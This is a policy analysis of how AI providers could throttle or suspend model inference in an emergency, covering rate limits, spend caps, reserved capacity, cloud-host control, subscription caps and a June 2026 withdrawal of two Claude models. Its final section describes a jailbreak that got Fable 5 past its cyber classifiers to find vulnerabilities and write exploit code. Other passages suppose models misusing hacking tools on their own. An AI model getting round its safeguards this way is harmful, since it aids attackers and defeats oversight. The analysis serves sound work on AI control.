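Google and the other providers could lower their monthly caps instead, but the effect would be erratic. If OpenAI reduced the Grow cap from $200,000 to $20,000 on the 20th of the month, a customer that had already spent $25,000 that month would immediately lose access until the next month, while one that had spent $2,000 could continue at full speed. The same reduction on the 1st would stop nobody at first.

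Google's ten-minute limits come closer to a throttle because they restrict the rate of spending on both input and output. But Google applies them only to some accounts, depending on the customer's billing history and account standing.

Customers who reach a cap get a fairly informative error message. Anthropic sends the same 429 error as for an ordinary rate limit, but with a message that the organization has crossed its monthly threshold and the date when access will return. The error also includes a code that software can recognize, and it omits the usual wait time in seconds because retrying is useless. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists four codes, which distinguish the cap OpenAI assigned from limits the customer set and from an empty credit balance.

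A Google customer that reaches its monthly cap loses service in every project on the billing account until the 1st of the next month. Google says that when a prepaid account's balance reaches zero, all the keys in all its projects stop working at the same time. Google can therefore already cut off a whole customer with one change of status, although it does this to collect payment.

Spending can exceed a cap because billing data arrives late. Caps that customers set on their own Google projects are enforced with a delay of about ten minutes, and Stephen and Babar warn that customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime. If the ten-minute limit held, a Tier 3 customer could overrun by about $200. Batch jobs and long agent sessions may also exceed the cap. OpenAI's *Spend limits* also warns that enforcement is not instantaneous, but describes the extra usage as small.

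A ten-minute delay might be acceptable in an emergency that unfolds over hours, but errors in the billing data would be harder to accept. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that in August 2025 a mistake in Google's pricing settings led it to charge developers for images they had never generated. One developer reported more than $70,000 in charges. Another developer's bill grew by a further $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted every key. Google promised to refund the charges, but a throttle based on spending would have slowed those developers for usage that never happened.

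### What a tier reveals about a customer

A tier is based on payment and history, which are somewhat connected with risk. Low starting limits restrict somebody who signs up with a stolen card to run a fraud campaign, because that person looks like any other new customer. But a patient criminal can afford $500 for higher limits, and OpenAI's tiers allow a cheaper method. For $200 in credits, 40 Build accounts could together use 40 million tokens a minute on Astra, as much as one Grow account. The credits would run out quickly at that speed, though, and OpenAI might notice that the accounts belonged to one person.

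A customer's tier does not indicate how essential its work is. A hospital testing a model to sort urgent referrals might spend $300 a month and be on Start, while a retailer rewriting a million product descriptions is on Scale. Cutting the lowest tiers first would hurt the hospital and reduce inference only slightly. Starting with the highest tiers would reduce it more, but could also affect hospitals, since a Scale customer may be a software company that serves them. The tier also does not depend on whether an organization is a single office or a business with a million users.

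Google's tiers are an even weaker guide, because spending on any Google Cloud service counts towards them. A company could reach Tier 3 by paying for data storage, without ever sending a request to a model. (Google's separate platform for cloud customers sorts them by total spending over the previous 30 days, according to Google Cloud, and counts a narrower range of services.)

### Vetted access

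Providers learn more about customers by checking them before granting access. OpenAI treats access to a model as separate from the usage tier, so a customer can qualify for the highest limits and still not have access to every model. It tells customers to check for model-specific requirements.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow for optional "Trusted Access and Verification Programs", through which customers can apply for models, features or capabilities that others do not get. The November 2026 usage policy added one for cybersecurity, the Cyber Verification Program, according to ConductAtlas. It covers dual-use research, which could help either defenders or attackers. To run such a programme sensibly, Anthropic would need to know who the applicants are and what they intend to do, and a usage tier records neither. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which apply to schools, already require customers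 to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service.

A list of vetted customers may not work as a list of exemptions, because a check made for one purpose may not suit another. A security firm might join the cyber programme because it uses Claude to find weaknesses in software. In a wave of AI-assisted break-ins, the firm might be one of the defenders who most needed the model. But if the model itself had begun to misuse hacking tools, the firm would be running some of the riskiest work. Anthropic could at least act quickly in that case, because its terms let it suspend a programme, or one customer's place in it, with only the notice that the programme's rules require.

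The hospital would probably not be on the list, because it never needed special capabilities and so had no reason to apply. To avoid throttling it, a provider would have to ask customers before an emergency how essential their work is, and check the answers, since every customer would have a reason to call its work essential.

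## What changes when capacity is reserved or a cloud company hosts the model?

A provider can lower an ordinary customer's limits without breaking a promise, but cutting reserved capacity is more serious because the customer has paid for it in advance. When a cloud company hosts a model, the company that built it may have no control over its usage limits.

### How companies sell reserved capacity

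In Amazon Bedrock's Reserved tier, a customer buys input and output tokens per minute separately, for one or three months at a time. The minimum purchase is 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per minute, according to AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*. Requests beyond the reservation go automatically to Standard, Bedrock's pay-as-you-go tier.

Microsoft sells provisioned throughput units (PTUs), each a fixed amount of processing capacity reserved for the customer's deployment. The number of tokens a unit can process depends on the model. According to Microsoft, one PTU handles 2,400 input tokens a minute on GPT-5.4 and 1,200 on GPT-5.5. Customers can use the same PTU quota for any supported model, so if Microsoft slowed one model in an emergency, a customer could try to move its units to another.

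Microsoft's "reservation," despite its name, is a separate purchase that lowers the price of PTUs, while the deployment holds the capacity. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate software contracts, warns that a reservation does not guarantee any capacity in a region. Microsoft notes that a customer that deletes its deployment keeps the reservation and has to cancel or exchange it separately.

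Google sells provisioned throughput for Claude at a fixed fee. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, customers can use it only through regional endpoints, which serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. It seems customers therefore can't reserve capacity for newer Claude models through this service.

Anthropic no longer sells its own form of reserved capacity, the Priority Tier. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes it as "legacy", although existing commitments continue. These last up to 12 months and cover one version of one model. Requests beyond the commitment fall back to the standard service.

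OpenAI sells reserved capacity through two products, both for Enterprise customers only. With Scale Tier, which covers models released before GPT-5.6, customers buy tokens per minute for at least 30 days. For newer models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers capacity in dollars per minute. A customer that reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 in one minute pays the extra 75 cents at the ordinary rate. Capacity bought through either product adds to the customer's ordinary rate limits.

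### What the insurer would pay

Suppose the insurer wants to reserve enough of GPT-5.4 for its 30 letters a minute. The letters come to 36,000 input tokens a minute and the summaries to 6,000 output tokens. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* counts each output token of this model as 6, so the insurer needs:

36,000 + (6 × 6,000) = 72,000 tokens a minute

OpenAI sells this capacity in units of 50,000 tokens a minute, at $300 a day each. The insurer would have to buy two, which cost $600 a day, or $18,000 for the minimum term. They would cover about 41 letters a minute.

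This is expensive for a business that keeps office hours. OpenAI also sells a faster pay-as-you-go service, and at the prices in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, each letter would cost 1.2 cents. The daily bill would be about $173 if letters arrived for eight hours a day, and only $518 if they arrived around the clock. The insurer would pay the difference mainly for assurance that capacity will be available when needed, and an emergency cut would remove that assurance.

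Microsoft uses the same kind of calculation, but leaves out cached input and divides the result by the tokens that one PTU can process. For GPT-5.4, the insurer would need 72,000 ÷ 2,400, or 30 PTUs. If it wanted all the processing in one region, it would have to buy Microsoft's minimum of 50. On Bedrock, the minimum purchase would give the insurer nearly three times the input capacity it uses.

The insurer would be using 72 per cent of its Scale Tier reservation. A 90 per cent cut to that reservation would leave room for only 4 letters a minute, though the insurer would not notice the same cut to its standard limit on Claude Fable 5.2. Other customers probably also reserve close to what they need at busy times, since they pay for capacity whether or not they use it. So a percentage cut to reserved capacity should reduce inference much more reliably than one to standard limits.

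Cutting a customer's reservation would throttle it only if the provider cut the standard limits too. On Bedrock, requests that no longer fit in a reduced reservation would go to Standard, at extra cost to the customer. Cutting only the standard quota would leave the reservation intact, since AWS keeps the two separate. If a customer has 200,000 reserved input tokens a minute and a standard quota of 1 million, a 90 per cent cut in the standard quota would leave it with 300,000 of its 1.2 million tokens a minute, a total cut of 75 per cent.

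### Who waits when capacity is short

Bedrock has three classes of service besides Reserved, and a customer's software can choose a class for each request. AWS set out the order among them in *Amazon Bedrock introduces Priority and Flex inference service tiers* (2025).

| Class | What AWS recommends it for | When capacity is short |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Critical work that cannot tolerate downtime | Uses capacity already set aside |
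| Priority | Critical work that faces customers, at a higher price | Goes ahead of Standard and Flex |
| Standard | Everyday work; the default | Waits for Priority |
| Flex | Work that can take longer, at a discount | Waits for Priority and Standard |

This order, in which the least urgent work slows down first, matters only when Bedrock is short of capacity. Cutting customers' quotas in an emergency would instead free up chips, so any Flex request that still fitted within its customer's quota might run faster than before. Priority, Standard and Flex also share one quota for each model, so a cut would not favour any of them. Each customer would decide how to use its remaining quota.

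To use the order, AWS would have to create a shortage by taking machines away from the model. Flex requests would then slow down first, followed by Standard. This would throttle customers without changing their limits, regardless of how close each was to its quota. It is unclear whether AWS could do this quickly and precisely.

AWS says that when capacity for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on Bedrock runs short, requests are "queued, rather than rejected", and that customers with steady workloads come first. This policy would hold back an attacker trying to expand suddenly, much as a ramp limit does. But if the emergency were short, most of the delayed requests would run later, unless the customers' software had timed out.

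A customer's class shows how much they will pay for speed, which is a poor guide to who should keep service. The hospital sorting urgent referrals might never have changed the default setting, while a criminal could pay for Priority. AWS also suggests Flex for agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. If the danger came from models acting on their own, slowing Flex first might happen to catch some of the riskiest work.

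### Who controls the limits

The same model can have different controllers on different platforms. The table covers Claude and OpenAI's GPT models on the three large cloud hosts. (Foundry is Microsoft's platform for AI models.)

| Model | Host and service | Who runs the inference | Who controls the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | AWS: Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude | AWS: Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
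| Claude | Google Cloud: Google managed | Google | Google |
| Claude | Google Cloud: Anthropic managed | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic |
| Claude | Microsoft: Foundry | Anthropic | Apparently Microsoft |
| GPT | Microsoft: Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| GPT | AWS: Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |

The two AWS services for Claude are the clearest case, because AWS and Anthropic describe the division of control in the same way. Even on Claude Platform on AWS, every request passes through an AWS gateway that checks the customer's identity before forwarding it. AWS could presumably stop requests there, although only Anthropic could lower a customer's rate limit. Customers could also stop their own batch jobs at the gateway while letting live requests through, using a sample AWS permissions policy that Anthropic publishes.

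Google's control over rate limits depends on which of its two Claude services a customer uses. Google manages the limits on the service it runs itself. In the other service, Google handles access and billing, and the inference runs on Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. That service's "Anthropic managed" label and its similarity to Claude Platform on AWS suggest that Anthropic sets the limits.

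Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, whether the service runs on Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's. However, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* directs customers who want higher limits to Microsoft, which also ties request quotas to the customer's type of Azure subscription. Either company could probably slow the service, Microsoft through its quotas and Anthropic through its control of inference. Anthropic also decided who could use at least one restricted model on Foundry, Claude Mythos Preview. Microsoft described access to that model as "solely at Anthropic's discretion".

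OpenAI's frontier models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, became generally available on Amazon Bedrock in 2026, a month after OpenAI revised an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). This made AWS another company that controls access to these models. They also fall under the same quota system as Claude, since the Bedrock endpoint described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* (2026) accepts software written for either OpenAI or Anthropic. AWS could in principle slow both companies' models on Bedrock without either company changing anything.

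Because control is divided this way, a developer acting alone would leave large gaps in emergency throttling. One business could hold six separate allowances for Claude, one through a direct account with Anthropic and one through each of the five services in the table. Four companies would control those allowances. Signing up for Claude Platform on AWS always creates a new Anthropic organization, and a customer's existing organization can keep running alongside it. If Anthropic cut only the limits it controls, customers could move their requests to Bedrock or to Google's own service.

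A customer whose software is already set up to switch between platforms could move quickly. Others would have to change the address, the model names and often the format of their requests. A new customer might also have no quota. In *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports quotas of zero for three families of Claude models, apparently because the account had too little usage history. A test request to Claude Sonnet 5 returned a 429 error. This is one user's report, but it suggests that new customers may not get access and that Google can block a customer from a whole family of models by setting that quota to zero.

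For Claude models launched after 26 May 2026, all versions in a family share one quota in each location, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models*. A customer therefore could not get around a cut in its Opus quota by switching to another of the newer Opus versions. But Google also could not use that quota to slow one faulty version without slowing the others. The global, United States and European Union endpoints have separate quotas, so a cut would have to cover all three.

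The company that controls the limits may not be the one that first learns of a danger. On Foundry, Anthropic's safety systems can flag content for Anthropic to review, even when the service runs on Microsoft's machines. On Bedrock, AWS alone processes customers' data, so it would probably see signs of misuse first, while Anthropic might know more about what the model can do.

### What the contracts promise

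Most promises about reserved capacity concern uptime, the share of time that a service is available. Bedrock's Reserved tier and Anthropic's Priority Tier both "target" 99.5 per cent. OpenAI promises 99.9 per cent for its Scale Tier in a contractual service-level agreement (SLA). Over 30 days, 99.5 per cent allows 3 hours and 36 minutes of downtime, and 99.9 per cent allows 43 minutes.

Microsoft promises 99.9 per cent uptime for OpenAI's models on Azure, according to Redress Compliance. If it falls short, it credits the customer 10 to 25 per cent of that month's charge.

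Whether a safety cut would break such a promise depends largely on how the provider worded it. Redress Compliance points out that Microsoft's availability promise covers only whether the service responds, not how long it takes, so Microsoft could slow every answer drastically without breaking it. The same slowdown could break OpenAI's separate promise on speed, which for GPT-5.4 on Scale Tier is more than 50 tokens a second. Refusing nine requests in ten would leave the remaining answers at full speed, but it might count as downtime, depending on whether the contract treats a 429 error as a response. A full suspension would use up the downtime allowed under a 99.9 per cent monthly promise in about 43 minutes.

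Service guarantees are sometimes weaker for the newest models. OpenAI's Fast mode has an uptime SLA for GPT-6.2 Astra but no speed SLA for any GPT-6 model. This gives OpenAI more room to slow the models that are most likely to cause an emergency.

The direct cost of a breach would be modest. If Microsoft's credits applied to the insurer's $18,000 monthly bill, the insurer would get back between $1,800 and $4,500. A host that billed $100 million a month for the affected service would owe at most $25 million. Once the largest credit was due, further downtime that month would add nothing to what the host owed. These amounts are unlikely to stop a company that believes lives are at risk. They matter more for cuts made on weak evidence, because a company that acted on several false alarms a year might have to pay each time.

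OpenAI's credits are less predictable. Its *Fast mode FAQ* says "eligible Enterprise agreements" may provide credits for missed speed targets, so the amount depends on what each customer negotiated. Customers would probably also dispute the reservation fee. If OpenAI cut the insurer's capacity by 90 per cent for three days, the insurer would have paid $1,620 for capacity it could not use.

OpenAI and Anthropic might avoid paying by relying on the suspension clauses in their general terms. It is unclear how far those clauses cover a partial cut to capacity that a customer has already paid for, particularly if the customer negotiated its own agreement. AWS and Google allow themselves to change ordinary quotas. AWS lists payment history and fraudulent use among its reasons for updating them, and Google warns that it may restrict access to maintain performance and "acceptable use". Neither company's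 stated reasons include a danger from the model itself.

A provider would probably be in a stronger legal position if a government ordered it to cut service than if it did so voluntarily. Contracts for online services commonly excuse failures caused by events outside the provider's control, and a binding order may count as one. A provider that slowed its service on its own judgement, or at a government's informal request, would have more trouble using that excuse. Providers therefore have a reason to ask for a formal order before cutting reserved capacity, and waiting for one would delay the cut.

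Cloud hosting also affects which company's terms bind the customer. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS have to accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, but Anthropic notes that an organization that has used Claude only through Bedrock may not have accepted them. Anthropic may therefore have no direct right to throttle that organization for breaking its usage policy. It would then have to persuade AWS to act under AWS's terms, or rely on any agreement it has with AWS.

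## How do subscription caps work, and how abruptly have providers changed their limits?

Subscribers pay a flat fee, so each extra request adds to the provider's costs without adding revenue. Providers cap usage to control those costs. They change the caps often, sometimes overnight, and these changes are the best evidence of how abruptly a company can slow down a whole class of customers.

### Five-hour and weekly caps

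Suppose one of the insurer's programmers subscribes to Claude. On most paid plans, she has two usage caps. One covers a session that starts with her first message, and it resets in full five hours later. The other covers a week and resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to her account. Her use of the chatbot, the desktop app and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, counts toward the same caps. She reaches them faster with long conversations, larger models and higher effort settings. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the $100-a-month Max plan allows five times as much use as the Pro plan, both per session and per week.

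The Fable models have their own cap. Subscribers to Max or the larger Ultra plan can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, while Pro subscribers have to pay for it separately, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

OpenAI uses similar windows for Codex, which shares an allowance with another product, ChatGPT Work. Morph's *Codex pricing*, a software vendor's guide from October 2026, lists what the $20 Plus plan includes every five hours. A subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, or 350 to 3,000 to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. A weekly cap applies as well, but OpenAI publishes no figures for it. The Pro plans, which start at $100, have only the weekly cap. The ranges are wide because OpenAI actually meters tokens, which it converts into paid units at a different rate for each model. (OpenAI calls these units credits, but they have nothing to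 do with the credits in a token bucket.)

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, had token limits per session and per week in April 2026, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. By June its plans included a monthly usage allowance. A subscriber who upgrades mid-month gets the new plan's allowance minus what they have already used, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

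The evidence on Google is more limited. In *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber to the Ultra plan for the coding tool Antigravity complains about a two-day wait for Claude models, although the plan's description had promised a quota that refreshed every five hours and no weekly limit. The subscriber later reported that Google had changed "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits".

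### What an emergency cut to the caps would do

Staggered reset times would make a weekly cap more useful as an emergency control, even though the cap limits how much people use and not how fast. Suppose resets are spread evenly over the week, every subscriber uses the whole cap at a steady pace, and Anthropic cuts the cap by 90 per cent, counting what people have already used that week. Nine in ten subscribers would lose access at once. Each would get it back at their next reset, work at the old pace for about 17 hours, and then lose it again. At any moment about one subscriber in ten would be working, so total use would fall by 90 per cent and stay there.

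For the programmer, this would be more like a suspension lasting six days out of seven than a throttle. A colleague who normally used less than a tenth of the cap would notice nothing. An attacker with ten accounts that reset at different times could keep working almost continuously.

Subscribers can also pay to continue after reaching a cap. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers who have turned this option on pay ordinary API prices beyond the cap until their money or monthly spend limit runs out, and they can set that limit to "unlimited". OpenAI sells extra usage to Plus and Pro subscribers, but those on its free plan and the $8 Go plan have to wait. Morph estimates that fixing a small bug with Astra costs 75 cents at these prices, which would not deter many criminals. If a provider cut its caps but kept selling extra usage, the cut would amount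 to a price rise.

OpenAI would also have to freeze banked resets, which let some subscribers refill their allowance whenever they choose. OpenAI's *How banked Codex resets work* also describes automatic resets, which OpenAI applies to accounts it selects. After an emergency, OpenAI could use these to give chosen customers a full allowance immediately instead of making them wait for the end of their week.

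Cutting the overall allowance might also just move people to a smaller model. If OpenAI reduced the Plus allowance by 90 per cent, a subscriber who switched from Astra to Luna could send 35 to 300 messages in five hours, compared with 5 to 45 on Astra before the cut. That would be fine if only Astra were dangerous, but the cut would be much less useful against a fraud campaign that could be run just as well with Luna.

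When a Codex user reaches a cap, any task already running continues until it finishes, subject to what OpenAI considers fair use. A coding agent can do a lot within one task, so a lower cap might not stop it for some time.

### Changes from March 2025 to September 2026

The table lists the main changes that companies have made to subscription and API limits. It includes increases because they also show how a company applies a new limit to many customers at once.

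| Date | Change | Notice | Customers affected | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | OpenAI limits image generation; size not announced | None | ChatGPT users with access to the tool | Free users get access within days |
| 28 August 2025 | Anthropic adds weekly caps | About a month | Claude subscribers | Weekly caps remain |
| September 2025 | OpenAI raises GPT-5 limits, by up to 17 times | None reported | API customers below the top tier | OpenAI has since replaced its tiers |
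| December 2025 | Google cuts free use of Gemini Flash from 250 requests a day to 20 | None | Developers on the free tier | Quota reportedly recovers |
| March 2026 | Anthropic makes five-hour allowances run out faster at peak hours | None | Free, Pro and Max | Removed for Claude Code on Pro and Max on 6 May |
| 4 April 2026 | Anthropic stops covering outside agent tools | Unclear | Pro and Max | Partly reversed in May |
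| 20 April 2026 | GitHub tightens Copilot limits and pauses sign-ups | None | Individual plans | Sign-ups reopen from 17 June |
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic doubles Claude Code's five-hour limits and raises API limits for Opus | None | Most paid plans; API customers | Weekly limits rise a week later |
| 13 May 2026 | Anthropic raises Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% | None reported | Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise | Half of the increase to end on 14 September, with 16 days' notice |
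| 12 July 2026 | OpenAI lifts the five-hour limit | None | Plus, Pro and Business | Restored for Plus on 25 August, with one day's notice |
| 20 July 2026 | Anthropic makes Pro subscribers pay separately for Fable 5 | A few days | Pro and standard Team seats | Still in force |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses sign-ups for its $200 plan | None reported | New subscribers | Reopened by 7 October with a lower allowance |

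Most of the cuts were due to a shortage of capacity. When ChatGPT's image generator surged in popularity in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run the models, and promised temporary limits (TechRadar, *‘Our GPUs are melting’*, 2025). *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he gave no figure for the limit on people already using the tool but planned to allow free users three images a day.

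Anthropic gave much more warning of its weekly caps. It cited account sharing and said that some people were running Claude around the clock, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. It expected the caps to affect fewer than 5 per cent of users, as The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) reported.

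Google made the deepest cut, and did so without warning. In *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported logging in to find the daily limit cut from 250 requests to 20. A Google employee replied that the company had lowered the free tier's limits to free up capacity for two products in heavy demand, Gemini 3 Pro and the image model Nano Banana Pro. After complaints about the lack of notice, the employee said that Google tries to give updates but in many cases needs to "act quickly". AI Scroll's *Gemini Usage Cutback Controversy*, a page on a small website, dates the cut to 7 December and reports that the Flash quota later recovered.

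This shows that a provider can cut limits by more than 90 per cent overnight for a whole class of customers. Total inference may not have fallen, however, because Google moved the capacity to other models and some of the developers said they had switched to a paid tier or another provider. In an emergency, Google would have to leave the freed chips idle, or at least keep the dangerous model off them.

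Anthropic's peak-hour change in March 2026 also shifted inference to other hours without necessarily reducing the total. On weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, subscribers used up their five-hour allowance faster, but their weekly limits stayed the same. Anthropic expected about 7 per cent of users to reach session limits they would not have reached before, and it advised people with heavy background jobs to run them at other times. For part of the month, it also doubled the usual allowance outside those hours, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

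Anthropic's method could be useful in an emergency. The company kept the allowance the same size but changed how fast usage counted against it, much as AWS could slow customers by raising a burndown rate. A provider could presumably apply the same method all day and at a higher rate.

### How precisely a provider can aim a cut

In four months of 2026, Anthropic set different limits by time of day, client software, product, model and plan. The peak-hour rule depended on the clock. The 50 per cent increase in May applied to Claude Code and not to the chatbot, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). In July, Fable 5 became a paid extra for Pro subscribers while Max subscribers kept it within their allowance. (A US government order had taken the model offline in June, for reasons that had nothing to do with these plans.)

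The restriction on client software is probably the most relevant to safety. From 4 April, subscribers could no longer use their plan's allowance through outside tools such as OpenClaw, which run Claude as an agent. The Next Web (2026) reported that some faced costs of up to 50 times what they had paid before. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that a person may send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. If the danger came from agents acting on their own, a provider could use this kind of restriction to slow many of them without affecting most people who type their own questions. It would not affect agents that used the API or the provider's own tools, such as Claude Code.

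GitHub blamed agents too when it tightened Copilot's limits, saying that long sessions running in parallel used far more computing power than its plans were designed for. On the same day, it stopped new individual subscribers from signing up and changed which models each plan included. A sign-up pause would help in an emergency by stopping people from opening new accounts to get around a cut. But GitHub's existing users could still get around the cut by upgrading, and GitHub (2026) pointed out that its Pro+ plan offered more than five times the limits of Pro.

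### When subscribers are not told

Users can mistake a deliberate cut in limits for a bug. On 23 March 2026, Claude Code users began reporting that sessions meant to last for hours were running out in minutes, and many suspected a bug. Anthropic explained its change to peak-hour limits on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026). The suspicion was reasonable, because a bug had drained users' allowances less than a month earlier. The peak-hour change may not explain every complaint, such as that of one subscriber whose usage went from 21 to 100 per cent on a single prompt.

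Something similar had happened in July 2025, when customers on Anthropic's $200 plan believed that it had quietly lowered their limits. SiliconANGLE's *Claude users experienced unannounced usage limit reductions* (2025) reported that the company was having technical trouble at the time, so the cause is hard to establish. OpenAI had a clearer case on 12 September 2025, when some ChatGPT users reached their GPT-4o limits too early. Its status page, *Increased Number of Users Reporting Rate Limit Errors with GPT-4o Model* (2025), shows that the company applied a fix 8 minutes after first reporting the problem and declared a full recovery 46 minutes after that first report.

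In an emergency, a provider might deliberately withhold some information about new limits, because an announcement would also warn an attacker. But if the provider said nothing for three days, honest subscribers would report bugs, ask for refunds and buy extra usage while its staff had more urgent work to do.

Even an announced cut can be hard to recognise. On 29 August 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code users that it would permanently raise their weekly limits by 25 per cent from 14 September. A temporary 50 per cent increase was then in force, so a user with a standard allowance of 100 would drop from 150 to 125, a cut of 17 per cent. Anthropic gave that figure in the same notice, but Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the notice "a few times" before concluding that it was bad news.

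### Pressure to reverse a cut

Anthropic loosened some limits when it secured new capacity. On 6 May 2026, it announced a deal for more than 220,000 GPUs at a SpaceX data centre. The same day, it stopped lowering Claude Code limits at peak hours, doubled five-hour limits and raised API limits for its Opus models, according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Competition probably led Anthropic to abandon its plan to remove Fable 5 from all subscriptions on 7 July. Hours before the deadline, it postponed the removal to 12 July, and later to 19 July, according to *Claude Fable 5 July 20 plan change* (2026), a newsletter article. In the end, Max subscribers kept the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or more a month for a subscription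 without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also describes competition as the likely reason.

OpenAI has used a rival's limits to win customers. When Anthropic restored support for outside agent tools in May, but with a separate monthly credit, some users said they were leaving for OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's Sam Altman offered new business customers two months of Codex free, Axios reported. A company that slowed its service for safety reasons could expect competitors to try to win over its customers too, at least if those competitors did not believe in the danger.

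OpenAI restored the five-hour limit in August because it smooths the load on the company's computers and stops casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance in one go, according to Thibault Sottiaux, the engineer in charge of Codex. Mendes reports in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* that subscribers heard about the change the evening before. The $100 and $200 plans remained exempt.

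### Large customers were mostly spared

The cuts mainly affected individuals and people who paid little or nothing. Anthropic's peak-hour rule covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, and GitHub's restrictions covered individual plans. Sottiaux's announcement left out Enterprise customers, who buy Codex usage under a separate system. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, Enterprise customers on flexible pricing have no fixed rate limits.

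Providers have cut some limits for paying API customers. Google, for example, lowered its ten-minute spending limit for Tier 2, but that tier's monthly cap is too low for large customers. None of the changes in the table sharply cut the limits of a large company that ran its daily business on a model. Such a cut might have happened under a private agreement, though a company whose service suddenly slowed by 90 per cent would have good reason to complain in public.

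Increases are also a weak test, because nobody has to stop working when a limit goes up. OpenAI raised its GPT-5 limit for small customers in Tier 1 from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000, according to Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*. Limits for Tiers 2 to 4 rose to between 2 and 2.5 times their old levels, and the top tier stayed at 40 million. Reversing the change in an emergency would have cut Tier 1 limits by 94 per cent and left the largest customers' limits unchanged.

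## What happened when a US order took two models offline in June 2026?

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users, including large companies. The US government had barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use the models, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Its other models stayed available. Although Anthropic suspended the two models rather than throttling them, this is still the closest thing to a real test of emergency throttling.

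The two models had been out for three days. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look useful for a cyberattack.

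### The jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

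Both sides accept that the bypass existed but disagree about how much it mattered. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. When the company tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask.

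Some in the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the issue with the company.

This dispute was mostly about *H*, the harm a measure would prevent in the earlier arithmetic comparing a throttle with a shutdown. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent almost no harm, however certain everyone was about the jailbreak. If the jailbreak gave access to the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, *H* could be very large. Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced.

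### An export rule, not a shutdown order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately. The Commerce Department did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. The letter covered transfers of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

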